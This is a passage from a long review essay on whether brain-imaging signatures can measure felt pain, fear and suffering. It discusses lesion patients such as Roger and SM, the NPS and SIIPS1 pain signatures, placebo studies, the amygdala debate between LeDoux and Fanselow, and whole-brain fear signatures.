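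If activity in the insula and anterior cingulate is what makes pain unpleasant, destroying these regions should take the unpleasantness away. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2015) tested this in a 55-year-old man identified as Roger. A herpes infection of the brain at age 28 had destroyed 90% of his insula, 99% of his anterior cingulate and all of his amygdala. He had severe amnesia, but his intelligence and language were normal.

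Roger put a hand in water at 0°C four times, on separate days. Each time, he first put the same hand in comfortably warm water. A curtain hid the tank, and the researchers did not tell him which temperature to expect. He rated the strength of the pain in two of the cold trials and its unpleasantness in the other two, with reminders every 30 seconds because of his amnesia. His ratings reached the maximum of 10 in three cold trials and 8.7 in the fourth, but stayed at or near zero in warm water.

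Roger also cried out, grimaced and pulled his hand out after an average of 87 seconds, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men. The healthy men were much younger on average, so the evidence that Roger was unusually sensitive is weaker than the evidence that he felt pain and disliked it. In an interview, he distinguished between feeling pain and minding it, saying that pricking his finger for a blood test was painful but didn't bother him as much because he had to do it.

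Feinstein and colleagues conclude that the insula, anterior cingulate and amygdala are not necessary for the suffering that comes with pain. A small piece of Roger's left insula survived, but earlier work had found that it was disconnected from the rest of his brain. However, his brain had 27 years to reorganise, so these regions may still produce unpleasantness in healthy people, and other regions may have taken over after the damage. Rainville's results are compatible with this possibility and with Feinstein and colleagues' suggestion that the missing regions mainly regulate pain, which would explain why Roger's reactions were so strong.

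Roger's case is also hard to reconcile with the idea that insula damage causes asymbolia, since he lost nearly all of his insula and still minded pain. Feinstein and colleagues note that the damage in the classic asymbolia cases often extended into neighbouring areas, including the secondary somatosensory cortex. Roger's secondary somatosensory cortex was intact on the left side.

The researchers tried to scan Roger's brain during pain, but he moved too much to get usable images, so nobody knows what a pain marker would have shown. The NPS has some of its largest positive weights in the insula, and destroyed tissue can't contribute to the score. Roger could therefore have scored low while in severe pain. For a patient with similar damage who couldn't speak, a low score would be very weak evidence of comfort.

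### Self-regulation and placebo

The NPS can also miss changes in reported pain in healthy brains. In *Distinct Brain Systems Mediate the Effects of Nociceptive Input and Self-Regulation*, Choong-Wan Woo and others applied painful heat to 33 volunteers. In some scans, the volunteers used mental imagery and silent self-talk to make the heat hurt more or less. They could both raise and lower their pain this way, even at temperatures above 48°C, which they judged painful in 95% of trials.

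Switching from reducing the pain to increasing it raised the pain ratings but had no detectable effect on the NPS score. The switch affected ratings about 63% as much as one step up in temperature did (a coefficient of 14.0, against 22.1). One step up in temperature also raised the NPS score by 2.41, so if the score tracked felt pain regardless of its cause, the switch should have raised it by about 1.5. It rose by 0.05 (p = 0.90), and the estimate is precise enough to rule out a rise of 1.5.

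The ratings instead correlated with activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the brain involved in motivation and reward, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low behind the forehead. The accumbens was less active when volunteers were trying to increase the pain, and it did not respond to temperature. Some volunteers may have given higher ratings because the researchers had asked them to make the pain worse. Woo and colleagues argue that this can't be the whole explanation, because the same brain activity also predicted pain from trial to trial and animal studies link these regions to pain. If they are right, the NPS failed to detect a real change in how much people hurt.

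Placebos raise the same problem. *Meta-analytic evidence for distinct neural correlates of conditioned versus verbally induced placebo* (Spisak, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 409 people in 16 studies that compared painful stimulation with and without a sham treatment. When researchers only told people that the treatment would help, pain ratings fell by an average of 9.2 points out of 100. The drop was 12.2 points in studies that added conditioning, in which researchers change the painful stimulus so that people experience relief with the treatment before the real test.

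Two earlier analyses of 20 placebo studies found that placebos had a negligible average effect on the NPS. The 2026 analysis found that people whose score fell more tended to report more relief, but the correlation was only −0.16, which accounts for about 2.5% of the variation in relief. The correlation was −0.19 in studies with conditioning and −0.10 in those without. Spisak and colleagues report this difference as significant (p = 0.034), but their test statistic of −1.83 gives that value only in a one-tailed test. A two-tailed test would give about 0.07, so the evidence that conditioning strengthens the link is weak.

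Placebos did reduce activity in the insula and the primary somatosensory cortex, so they act at least partly on regions that process injury. But the NPS captures very little of the relief they bring, whereas the opioid remifentanil cut the score roughly in half. A drug company that tested treatments with the NPS could therefore detect the effect of an opioid but miss that of a therapy that helped patients think differently about their pain.

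### Signatures of what the NPS misses

Researchers designed the second signature mentioned earlier, the stimulus intensity independent pain signature (SIIPS1), to capture some of this missing variation. Using 6,740 images from 137 people exposed to painful heat, they removed everything that the temperature and the NPS score could predict. They then trained a model to predict the remaining differences in pain ratings, such as when the same heat with the same NPS score hurt more on one trial than on another.

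Some of SIIPS1's weights are in regions that receive signals about injury, such as the insula and thalamus, but their pattern there differs from that of the NPS. Others are in regions that respond little or not at all to the strength of the heat. For example, more activity in the nucleus accumbens and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex generally predicts less pain. In 46 new people, SIIPS1 and the NPS each explained variation in single-trial ratings that the other did not (6.7% and 6.3%, respectively). Unlike the NPS, SIIPS1 also accounted for part of the effect of expectations and of a sense of control over the pain.

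SIIPS1 leaves most of the placebo effect unexplained, and its correlation with placebo relief in the 2026 analysis was only −0.16. Because it was trained on ratings of how much heat hurt, it is a broader measure of pain rather than a measure of suffering.

People also show pain in their faces. In *A distributed brain response predicting the facial expression of acute nociceptive pain*, Picard, Kunz and colleagues (2024) tested whether existing signatures could predict these expressions. They scored volunteers' facial movements, such as lowered brows and tightened eyelids, during moderately painful heat. The correlation with facial expression was 0.06 for the NPS and 0.07 for SIIPS1, neither statistically significant. A signature trained on how negative people felt during painful heat did no better, with a correlation of 0.05.

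Picard and colleagues then trained a new signature on the facial scores. Its predictions correlated at 0.54 with the scores of trials left out of the training. Part of this success must come from detecting facial movement, since the motor cortex has some of the largest weights, but the whole-brain signature predicted facial expression better than the motor cortex alone. When the heat hurt but the volunteer's face stayed still, the signature's response was about the same as for painless warmth, so it would miss the pain of someone who keeps a straight face. Picard and colleagues had no data on faked expressions of pain or on faces showing other emotions, so the signature might also respond to someone pretending to be hurt.

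Each of these signatures tracks the measure researchers used to train it, and different measures of the same burn can give conflicting results. Researchers would have to train a marker of suffering on reports of suffering, which they did not do for any of these signatures.

### Ongoing chronic pain

People live with chronic pain for years, and its effect on their lives depends on more than its intensity. Gerrans cites work suggesting that the brain changes in some chronic conditions, such as unexplained low back pain, are mainly in regions linked to emotion. If so, a signature trained on brief burns probably relies on the wrong brain regions to measure these conditions.

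Many early studies of chronic pain avoided this problem by causing a second, temporary pain. *Neuroimaging-based biomarkers for pain* describes one that distinguished patients with chronic back pain from healthy people with 92.3% accuracy, using their brain responses to electric shocks on the back. This shows that the patients' brains reacted differently to the shocks, but not how much their backs hurt before the shocks began.

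The personalised fibromyalgia models of 2026 did target ongoing pain. Neuroscience News' *AI Decodes the “Brain Fingerprint” of Chronic Pain* reproduces the abstract of the study, which had only two participants. The models predicted pain from patterns of communication between brain regions. Their predictions correlated with the patients' own ratings at 0.40 to 0.61 for one person and 0.51 to 0.65 for the other, depending on whether the models tracked changes over minutes or between sessions. The models needed far more scans than such studies usually collect.

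Neither model worked on the other person. Two people are too few to show that every patient's chronic pain is unique, and larger studies may find groups of patients with similar patterns. In *Predicting pain location from resting-state brain fMRI*, Cummings, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) looked for such groups among 275 people with chronic low back pain. They found patterns of brain connectivity that were associated with different patterns of pain, numbness and tingling on hand-drawn body maps. But these patterns describe the kind and location of a patient's pain, so they can't replace a model of its current severity.

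The fibromyalgia models were trained on ratings of pain intensity. Gerrans argues that the most effective treatments for chronic pain work on how patients regulate and interpret their emotions. A patient who still rated the pain 6 out of 10 but no longer dreaded the next day would be suffering less, yet an accurate model of intensity would show no improvement.

### The cost of specificity

Researchers want a pain marker to stay low during other kinds of distress, as the NPS mostly did when heartbroken people looked at photographs of their ex-partners. A measure of suffering should have risen, because heartbreak is a form of suffering.

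Let q be the share of suffering people who are in bodily pain, s the marker's sensitivity to that pain, and f how often it responds to suffering without bodily pain. The share of suffering people it detects is then:

qs + (1 − q)f

Suppose that 100 people are suffering, of whom 40 are in pain and 60 are grieving or dreading something. A marker that detects 90% of people in pain and never responds to grief or dread would detect 36 of the 100. If it also responded to half of the people in grief or dread, it would detect 66, but a doctor could no longer use a positive reading to decide whether to give a painkiller. Making the marker more specific to pain means it detects fewer of the people in grief or dread, and even a perfect pain marker would miss all 60 of them.

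Gerrans describes patients born without the ability to feel pain who are still distressed by images of other people's injuries. A marker that responded only to their own bodily pain would stay low however much they suffered.

Some researchers have tried to build signatures of negative emotion in general, which would have a higher f by design. But a marker of suffering also has to stay low for the marathon runner who is in pain and delighted. To train such a marker, researchers would need scans of people who feel equally strong pain but mind it to different degrees, and scans of people who suffer without pain. Experiments like Rainville's could supply some scans of the first kind, though an hour of hypnosis in a laboratory doesn't reproduce the effects of years of illness well.

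## The amygdala, defensive reactions and felt fear

The brain and body can react to a threat without the person feeling afraid, just as nociception can occur without pain. Research on these reactions has centred on the amygdala, which journalists often call the brain's fear centre. Neuroscientists largely agree that it is part of the defensive circuit, the pathways that detect threats and drive freezing, flight and bodily arousal. They disagree about whether it also produces the feeling of fear, and therefore about what amygdala activity on a brain scan indicates.

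### From a tone to a frozen rat

Researchers worked out the circuit mainly in rats, using Pavlovian threat conditioning. An experimenter plays a tone and then gives the rat a mild electric shock. After a few pairings, the tone alone makes the rat freeze and its heart beat faster. LeDoux and Pine (2016), in *Using Neuroscience to Help Understand Fear and Anxiety*, trace the path from the threat to the reaction, and other reviews add detail:

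1. Signals about the tone reach the lateral nucleus of the amygdala. *Behavioral change* describes a fast route to the amygdala through the thalamus and midbrain, and a slower one through the cortex that carries more processed information.
2. Signals about the shock reach the amygdala too. When the two coincide, connections there change, so that later the tone alone can set off the rest of the circuit.
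3. The lateral nucleus activates the central nucleus, which organises the reaction.
4. The central nucleus acts through the hypothalamus, which controls changes such as a faster heartbeat, and through the periaqueductal gray, a region in the middle of the midbrain. According to *The brain-body disconnect*, the upper part of the periaqueductal gray is important for fight and flight, and the lower and outer parts for immobility.

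The two outputs in the last step are separate. *A return to the psychiatric dark ages with a two-system framework* (Fanselow and Pennington, 2018) cites experiments in which damage to the hypothalamus disrupted the bodily changes but not freezing, while damage to the periaqueductal gray did the reverse. Another branch runs from the lateral nucleus through the basal nucleus to the nucleus accumbens and controls learned actions, such as avoiding the place where the shock happens.

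Studies of people with amygdala damage show that the human circuit is at least similar. Unlike healthy people, these patients don't sweat in response to the cue after conditioning. *Prefrontal cortex, amygdala, and threat processing* notes that they can still say which cue came before the shock. Patients with damage to the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, have trouble doing so.

Such damage is usually years old, and the brain may have reorganised around it. In *The human amygdala in threat learning and extinction*, Meijer, Carpino and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using focused ultrasound to disturb the amygdala briefly in 25 healthy people. The volunteers saw four pictures of snakes, two of which came with a shock half the time and two of which never did. The researchers applied real ultrasound during one picture of each kind and sham ultrasound during the other two,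 and measured sweating.

They modelled the learning with a standard equation:

V′ = V + α(λ − V)

V is how strongly the cue predicts a shock before a trial, and V′ is the updated value afterwards. λ is 1 if the shock comes and 0 if it doesn't, and α is the learning rate. With an α of 0.3, V rises from 0 to 0.3 after the first shock and to 0.51 after the second. The learning rate was lower in volunteers who received ultrasound to the amygdala than in another 25 who received it to the hippocampus. The amygdala group's sweating took longer to differ between the dangerous snake and the safe one, with the delay mainly between the third and fifth trials. Their reactions to the dangerous snake also faded faster once the shocks stopped.

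The ultrasound had no detectable effect on how unpleasant or arousing the volunteers said the snakes were. But they gave these ratings only once, after the whole task, and their sweating had caught up by the end of the learning phase. Any feeling of fear could also have been delayed and then caught up, so the ratings don't establish that the ultrasound changed the reaction while leaving the feeling the same.

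### One system or two

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, who has spent much of his career studying this circuit, used to call it the fear system. LeDoux (2014) describes this as a mistake, because most people use "fear" to mean a feeling. According to *Putting the “mental” back in “mental disorders”*, many researchers who studied defensive behaviour in animals took "fear" to mean a physiological state with no feeling attached, but used the word in its everyday sense when they discussed patients, so the public concluded that feelings of fear came from the amygdala.

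LeDoux and Pine propose that defensive reactions and the feeling of fear come from two different systems. Circuits mostly below the cortex, including the amygdala, detect threats and drive the reactions, largely without consciousness. In their view, the feeling of fear comes from the cortex, especially the prefrontal and parietal areas, which also produce every other conscious experience. The amygdala influences the feeling indirectly, for instance by arousing the body and the rest of the brain.

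Four kinds of evidence persuaded them:

- People's reports of fear do not correlate well with their behaviour or bodily reactions.
- Threatening images that people don't consciously notice still raise amygdala activity and cause bodily reactions.
- The same happens in blindsight, in which damage to the visual cortex leaves people with no conscious sight on one side.
- Some people with amygdala damage can still feel fear.

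Electrical stimulation provides a more direct test. *How do Faces Influence Behavior?* describes a study by Inman and others in which stimulating the amygdala changed heart rate, breathing or sweating in eight people, only one of whom reported feeling afraid.

Michael Fanselow and Zachary Pennington think that a single "central fear generator" drives the feeling, the behaviour and the bodily changes together. The amygdala is a major part of this generator, but not all of it. They suggest that feeling afraid takes a stronger signal than the bodily reaction does, so an image too brief to notice, or a weak electrical current, might produce the reaction without the feeling. They also think that reported fear and bodily reactions are more strongly correlated than LeDoux and Pine suggest. In conditioning experiments, for example, sweating and reported fear rise and fall together, and errors in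 measuring each would make the correlation look weaker than it is.

The threshold account can be tested because it predicts that reactions should sometimes occur without fear, but fear should never occur without reactions. If the systems were fully independent, fear should also occur without reactions, but Fanselow and Pennington know of no such case. This is a good argument against full independence, but a weaker one against LeDoux and Pine's proposal. They think that the circuits interact, so fear arising in the cortex could easily set off a bodily reaction.

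Fanselow and Pennington object that if reactions can't reveal feelings, scientists can learn little about fear in animals, young children or anyone else who can't describe it. Verbal reports are also flawed, since a soldier, for example, may play down fear. These would be real problems for research, but they don't bear on whether the two-system view is true. LeDoux (2022), in *As soon as there was life, there was danger*, argues that the ability to detect and respond to danger may be older than nervous systems. If so, a response to danger doesn't by itself show that an organism feels afraid.

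The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp went further than Fanselow and Pennington and held that circuits below the cortex generate the feeling of fear themselves. He called these circuits the FEAR system, using capitals to distinguish the name from the ordinary word. *Cross-Species Affective Neuroscience Decoding of the Primal Affective Experiences* summarises his evidence. Electrical stimulation of the system produces strong negative reactions in every mammal tested, and these reactions persist if surgeons remove the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, early in life. Animals also learn from the stimulation as they would from a punishment, so it matters to them in some way.

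A defender of the two-system view can accept all of this, because a nonconscious circuit might also produce learning and escape. *Affect before diagnosis* (2026), which applies Panksepp's ideas to psychiatry, concedes that no experiment can demonstrate that these states are felt. The result from human stimulation seems to count against Panksepp, since seven of the eight people reported no fear, but the amygdala may not be the most important part of his system. *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience* describes experiments in cats in which damage to the periaqueductal gray abolished the rage produced by stimulating the amygdala, while stimulating the periaqueductal gray produced rage without the amygdala. If fear works the same way, stimulating the amygdala is a poor test of where the feeling arises.

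### People without amygdalas

The best-known patient in this debate is a woman whom researchers call SM. Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare genetic condition, destroyed the amygdala on both sides of her brain. Her intelligence, memory and language are normal. In *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (2011), Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues tried to frighten her when she was 44.

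SM had told researchers for years that she hated snakes and spiders, but in an exotic pet shop she held a snake for over three minutes, stroked its scales and touched its tongue. She asked 15 times whether she could touch one of the larger, more dangerous snakes, and the staff had to stop her from touching a tarantula. She never rated her fear in the shop above 2 out of 10. In a haunted house, she led a group of strangers through dark corridors and startled one of the actors by poking him in the head. She rated her fear there at zero throughout, though she said she was as excited as on a rollercoaster.

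She also watched ten clips from frightening films and reported little or no fear, while other films made her feel disgusted, sad or happy as intended. Over three months, a handheld computer prompted her 156 times to rate her feelings using 50 emotion words. She always gave the lowest possible rating to "afraid", "scared", "fearful" and "nervous". She had been held up at knifepoint and at gunpoint, and remembered being upset and angry, but not afraid.

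These results suggest that SM needed an amygdala to feel fear, or at least that losing it early in life had prevented her from feeling fear. But all the threats came from outside her body. Feinstein and colleagues predicted that danger signals from inside the body might still frighten her, because these signals could reach the brainstem without passing through the amygdala.

The University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal* (2013) reports that SM and two other women with the same kind of damage all panicked after taking one deep breath of air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which causes a feeling of suffocation. They gasped, their hearts raced, and they tried to tear off their masks. They described the sensation as panic and said it was completely new to them. Only 3 of 12 healthy volunteers panicked.

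Before the gas arrived, many of the healthy volunteers were sweating and their heart rates had risen, but the patients were calm. John Wemmie, the study's senior author, had expected the patients to stay calm because earlier work showed that the amygdala detects carbon dioxide in mice. According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, SM uses words such as "fear" and "anxiety" appropriately in conversation, so there is no obvious reason to dismiss her report.

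The researchers suggest that a healthy amygdala may normally inhibit panic, which would explain why the patients panicked more often than the volunteers. The evidence for this is weak. If 6 of the 15 people would have panicked regardless of the state of their amygdalas, all three patients would be among those 6 by chance about 4% of the time. But a single patient's panic is enough to show that someone can feel intense fear without an amygdala.

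In *Panic Anxiety in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Lesions*, Khalsa, Feinstein and colleagues (2016) retested the other two women, who are identical twins, with isoproterenol, a drug resembling adrenaline that acts on the body, making the heart pound and the breath feel short. Both twins reported more fear and anxiety at the highest dose, and one had a full panic attack, as did 4 of 15 healthy volunteers. The twin who didn't panic felt no breathlessness, whereas every volunteer did. The amygdala may therefore help people sense changes in their bodies, which would affect fear indirectly.

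LeDoux and Pine treat such patients as evidence that defensive reactions and felt fear depend on two separate systems. Fanselow and Pennington reply that the patients' reactions were intact too. The women who gasped in their masks felt fear, but their hearts also raced and they tried to escape, and the twins sweated about as much as the volunteers. In the pet shop, SM felt neither fear nor an urge to back away. The patients therefore responded differently to external and internal threats, but evidence for the two-system view would have to show a difference between their reactions and their feelings.

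This reply seems right, but it makes the proposed fear generator hard to test. Fanselow and Pennington explain the panic by saying that very close threats, such as suffocation, depend more on the periaqueductal gray, and that other regions may take over when the amygdala is missing. The generator can then include whichever regions happen to be working. The patients do show that fear doesn't always come from the amygdala, but neither side now claims that it does.

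### Looking for the circuit in human scans

If the human amygdala learns about threats as a rat's does, it should respond more to a cue that predicts a shock than to a safe one. Brain scans often fail to show this. The best-known meta-analysis of human conditioning studies, which Miquel Fullana and others published in 2016, found no robust amygdala response. Some researchers attributed this to signal loss, because the amygdala is close to cavities in the skull that weaken the BOLD signal.

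Visser, Bathelt and colleagues (2021), in *Robust BOLD Responses to Faces But Not to Conditioned Threat*, tested this explanation with scans of 98 people. The volunteers saw pictures of two neutral faces and two houses. A shock followed one face and one house about half the times they appeared. The insula, the thalamus and the middle of the cingulate responded more to the pictures that predicted a shock, but the amygdala responded more to the safe ones. In the same scans, the amygdala responded strongly to faces compared with houses, so a poor signal couldn't explain the result.

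Blood oxygen measurements can be sensitive enough to detect learned threat responses in the amygdala. *Hemodynamic responses in amygdala and hippocampus distinguish between aversive and neutral cues* found that ten training trials were enough for oxygen levels in the rat amygdala to differ between a threatening cue and a neutral one.

A better explanation is that the human amygdala does respond to threat, but only briefly. *Temporally and anatomically specific contributions of the human amygdala* (Wen, Raio and colleagues, 2022) combined scans of 601 people, about a third of whom had an anxiety disorder or post-traumatic stress disorder. Two coloured lights sometimes ended in a shock, and a third never did. Over the whole session, the amygdala responded only slightly more to the threatening lights than to the safe one, with an effect size of 0.12. In the first four trials the effect size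 was 0.51, conventionally a medium effect. The response then faded quickly, as it does in rats, and late in the session the amygdala responded more to the safe light.

This may explain part of the result from Visser and colleagues, who averaged over trials from across the session, including some before the first shock. Wen and colleagues estimate that a study needs about 80 people to detect the early response three times out of four, and that even 500 are not enough if researchers average over every trial. *Aversively conditioned context enhances visual size illusion via stimulus-specific neural networks* (2025) found no amygdala response in a group of 16, which is unsurprising with so few people. *Fear extinction retention in children, adolescents, and adults* (2025) scanned 104 people as they responded to a threat they had learned about earlier, and found activity mainly in the insula and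 the anterior cingulate.

An effect that takes a sample of 80 people to detect is of little use for diagnosing an individual. If individual differences in the data from Wen and colleagues follow a bell curve, their test statistics imply that about 66% of people responded more to the threatening light than to the safe one during the first four trials. Over the whole session the figure was about 54%, close to chance. The NPS often scored above 90% on this kind of forced-choice comparison, but the lights in this study came with only a mild shock and may not have frightened people much.

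### Flowers, faces and rewards

The amygdala also responds when there is no threat. Balderston, Schultz and Helmstetter showed people pictures of snakes and flowers, and found that new pictures raised amygdala activity more than repeated ones, even when the pictures were of flowers. The neutral faces that activated the amygdala in the study by Visser and colleagues weren't frightening either, though faces usually matter more to people than houses do. The amygdala responds to surprised expressions as well as fearful ones.

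The amygdala is also involved in reward. According to *From hidden springs to endless oceans* (2026), researchers first studied it almost entirely through threats, and only later recognised its part in pleasant emotions and in seeking rewards. *Behavioral change* likewise describes it as marking experiences as good or bad, and so as things to approach or avoid.

A better scanner would only partly solve this problem, because cells with different functions are mixed within small parts of the amygdala. In rats, some neurons in the basal nucleus signal that a shock is coming, while others help the animal learn that the danger has passed. A single voxel would combine their activity. The signal from the threat neurons is also faint, since conditioning raises the overall firing rate in a rat's amygdala by an average of only 0.4 to 1 spikes per second.

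Snakes fascinated SM and the haunted house excited her, so salient things can capture attention without an amygdala. Her case doesn't rule out that a healthy amygdala responds to whatever is salient, a possibility also raised in the dispute over the pain matrix. Any such response would make amygdala activity a less reliable marker of fear.

### Inferring fear from amygdala activity

Suppose a scan shows strong amygdala activity in a patient who can't speak. The patient might be afraid, but a new nurse's face or the prospect of something pleasant could also cause this activity. By Bayes' rule, the probability of fear would stay low unless a threat was already likely.

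If doctors could rule out these alternatives, they would have reasonable evidence of a defensive reaction. How far this supports felt fear depends on the theory. Fanselow and Pennington's view implies that a strong response would probably come with fear, though a weak one might not. LeDoux and Pine would want evidence that the relevant parts of the cortex were also active, while someone who agreed with Panksepp might look for activity lower in the brain, in the periaqueductal gray. Fanselow and Pennington advise researchers to use several measures, because many things besides threat can make the heart race, and an animal may keep still for many reasons other than fear.

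Low amygdala activity is weak evidence that a person is not afraid. It would be especially weak for someone struggling to breathe, because the patients who inhaled carbon dioxide were terrified despite having no working amygdala. Even in a healthy brain, the amygdala's response to a learned threat can fade within a few trials while the shocks continue.

Researchers who want a marker of felt fear have therefore moved beyond the amygdala and trained classifiers on activity across the whole brain. They also have to choose carefully what to train the classifiers to recognise, because *A distributed fMRI-based signature for the subjective experience of fear* found that a pattern trained to recognise conditioned threats could not predict how afraid people said they felt.

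## Whole-brain signatures of fear and negative emotion

To train a marker of felt fear, researchers frighten people in a scanner and ask them how afraid they are. In *A distributed fMRI-based signature for the subjective experience of fear* (2021), Feng Zhou and others showed 67 volunteers 80 photographs of people, animals and scenes for six seconds each. The volunteers imagined being in each situation and rated their fear from 1 to 5. For each person, the researchers combined the brain responses to photographs with the same rating, which gave 333 brain images in all.

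They then fitted one map of weights, the visually induced fear signature (VIFS), using support vector regression. In its standard form, this method minimises

½ Σᵢ wᵢ² + C Σⱼ max(0, |yⱼ − ŷⱼ| − ε)

where wᵢ is the weight of voxel i, yⱼ is the fear rating for image j, and ŷⱼ is the predicted rating. The first term keeps the weights small. The second penalises wrong predictions but ignores errors smaller than ε, and C sets the balance between the two. As with the NPS, the score is a weighted sum of voxel values.

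### How well the fear signature works

Within individuals, the predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.89 in volunteers left out of the training and at 0.87 in 20 new people. These correlations are inflated because each person contributed at most five averaged images. The correlation was about 0.4 for single pictures. It was also lower, at 0.57, when the researchers pooled everyone's averaged images, probably because baselines differ between people, as they do for the NPS. In forced-choice tests, the VIFS distinguished strong from weak fear with 100% accuracy in both groups, and with 87% accuracy in 31 people from a Japanese study of animal fears.

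A model trained only on voxels in the amygdala did much worse than the whole-brain model, with a pooled correlation of 0.26. Models restricted to a cortical network associated with consciousness, or to a group of subcortical regions, also fell well short. But about 10,000 voxels picked at random from across the brain were enough for good predictions.

These results count against using any one region as a marker, but they don't show where the feeling of fear comes from, because some of the predictive activity may come from looking harder at the picture or preparing to run.

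### Fear and other unpleasant emotions

The VIFS could not reliably distinguish a cue that predicted a shock from a safe one. Its accuracy was 57% for tones and 62% for visual cues, neither significantly better than chance. Zhou and colleagues conclude that felt fear and conditioned threat have separate patterns. They add that the VIFS can't simply measure arousal, because the threatening visual cues made people sweat more, yet the VIFS did not reliably distinguish them from safe ones. But the conclusion about separate patterns depends on how afraid the cues made people, because if they were frightening, the VIFS failed to detect real fear.

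Another 120 people rated the photographs online, 20 for each of six qualities. A picture's average VIFS score correlated only a little more strongly with how frightening it was (0.77) than with how arousing (0.66) or disgusting (0.64) it was, how much anger it caused (0.63) or how sad it was (0.60). Frightening pictures also tend to be upsetting in other ways, so we can't tell from these correlations how the VIFS would respond to something disgusting but harmless.

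*A Sensitive and Specific Neural Signature for Picture-Induced Negative Affect* (Chang, Gianaros and colleagues, 2015) had already introduced a broader signature, the picture-induced negative emotion signature (PINES), trained on 121 people and tested on another 61. It separated strong from weak negative emotion with 93.5% accuracy. On the same data, the VIFS predicted fear better (a pooled correlation of 0.57, against 0.38 for the PINES), while the PINES predicted general negative emotion better (0.72, against 0.29 for the VIFS).

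The PINES did not respond to painful heat. Chang and colleagues see this as a strength, since a marker of arousal or salience should have responded. But it would be a serious limitation in a marker of suffering, because the PINES response could stay low while someone was in agony.

### Felt fear and sweating

A more direct way to separate fear from arousal is to train one classifier on each. In *Multivoxel pattern analysis reveals dissociations between subjective fear and its physiological correlates*, Taschereau-Dumouchel, Kawato and Lau (2019) scanned 31 people who strongly feared at least one animal. The volunteers saw 3,600 pictures of 30 kinds of animal and 10 kinds of object. They rated their fear of each animal before the scan, and the researchers measured their sweating during it.

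Averaged across volunteers, the more frightening animals caused more sweating, with a correlation of 0.43. One classifier was trained to predict the fear ratings and another to predict the sweating. Both scored about 0.85 on averaged brain images, where guessing scores 0.5, but only about 0.62 on single images. Each could also partly predict what the other was trained on. In 12 new people, the sweating classifier still predicted fear, but the fear classifier no longer predicted sweating.

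The researchers then compared predictions region by region. Activity in the amygdala and parts of the insula predicted sweating better than fear, while activity in several prefrontal areas predicted fear better. This fits LeDoux and Pine's two-system view.

However, many visual areas at the back of the brain also predicted fear better. Each volunteer gave one fear rating per animal, so every picture of a snake had the same rating, whereas sweating varied from picture to picture. The fear classifier may therefore have partly learned what commonly feared animals look like. The volunteers also gave their ratings beforehand, without seeing any pictures, so the ratings reflect what they believed about their fears as well as what they felt in the scanner. When Zhou's group tested this classifier on its own volunteers, the pooled correlation with momentary fear was below 0.27.

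*A neural signature for the subjective experience of threat anticipation under uncertainty* describes a signature of anxious waiting that avoids the problem of advance ratings. In a test on 65 people, the signature's predictions correlated at 0.56 with how anxious people said they felt and at 0.22 with their skin conductance, a measure of arousal. The signature therefore tracks reported anxiety more closely than arousal, but is not independent of it.

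The strength of the link between sweating and fear also depends on the threat. *Subjective and psychophysiological response to pictures of ancestral and modern threats* reports a strong link for pictures that simulated heights, but not for pictures of venomous snakes. A single correction for arousal would therefore not work for every kind of fear.

### What unpleasant experiences share

Pain and other unpleasant experiences activate many of the same brain regions. *Common brain activations for painful and non-painful aversive stimuli* (Hayes and Northoff, 2012) pooled published scans and found that the overlap made up 24% of the voxels activated by pain and 35% of those activated by unpleasant but painless stimuli. But the patterns within the shared voxels may differ, so the overlap doesn't establish a common code for unpleasantness.

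Čeko, Kragel and colleagues (2022), in *Common and stimulus-type-specific brain representations of negative affect*, looked for such a code. They gave 55 people painful pressure, painful heat, unpleasant sounds such as a knife scraping a bottle, and unpleasant pictures, each at four intensities. After each stimulus, the volunteers rated how much they wanted to avoid the experience in future. The researchers then fitted five models at once. The common model had to predict the rating of every stimulus. Each of the other four had to predict the ratings for one type of stimulus and zero for the rest:

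target for specific model k = the rating, if the stimulus is of type k; 0 otherwise

The table shows the average correlation within each person between predicted and actual ratings, in people left out of the training.

| Stimulus | Common model | Model for that stimulus |
|---|---|---|
| Painful pressure | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Painful heat | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Unpleasant sounds | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Unpleasant pictures | 0.49 | 0.64 |

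The common model relied on regions such as the middle of the cingulate, the front of the insula, the amygdala and the medial prefrontal cortex. The specific models relied more on sensory areas, such as the visual cortex for pictures. Čeko and colleagues conclude that negative feeling has a shared part and a stimulus-specific part.

They also estimated the size of each part. For painful pressure, the common model alone explained 33% of the variation in a person's ratings, the pressure model alone explained 34%, and the two jointly explained another 10%. If these figures come from each person's four average ratings, as the description of the analysis suggests, they mean little, because two predictors made of random numbers would explain two-thirds of the variation among four points on average. The correlations in the table are better evidence that both parts exist.

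In further tests, mostly on 401 new people, the models gave the right result in 49 of 55 cases. But when a model was not supposed to respond, any response that was not statistically significant counted as correct. Some of the groups had only 32 people, so a few of these successes may be responses too small to detect.

The common model could not predict how unpleasant people found recordings of crying and gunshots (a correlation of −0.07), which matters a good deal for the question of suffering. The sound model could not either, although it did predict responses to the scraping knife. Both models seem to track what makes a noise grating, but not the distress that comes from understanding what a sound means.

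### Heights, spiders and other people

Fear may not have a single brain pattern. Wang, Kragel and Satpute (2024), in *Neural Predictors of Fear Depend on the Situation*, showed 21 people clips of about 20 seconds involving heights, spiders or social encounters, and asked how afraid each clip made them. They used a searchlight analysis, which trains a model on a small cluster of neighbouring voxels and repeats this across the brain. Most areas that predicted fear did so only in some situations. According to Northeastern University's *Afraid of spiders?*, the amygdala carried information about fear of heights but not some of the other fears. Scimex's *Spiders or heights?* adds that simple differences in what the clips showed or meant could not explain the results.

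With only 21 people, however, chance could make an area look more selective than it is. Suppose an area predicts fear in all three situations, but the study has only a 50% chance of detecting this in each. If the three tests are independent, the area will pass at least one of them 87.5% of the time but all three only 12.5% of the time. Of such areas that pass at least one test, six in seven would wrongly appear to depend on the situation. A searchlight also can't test a pattern that spans distant regions, such as the VIFS.

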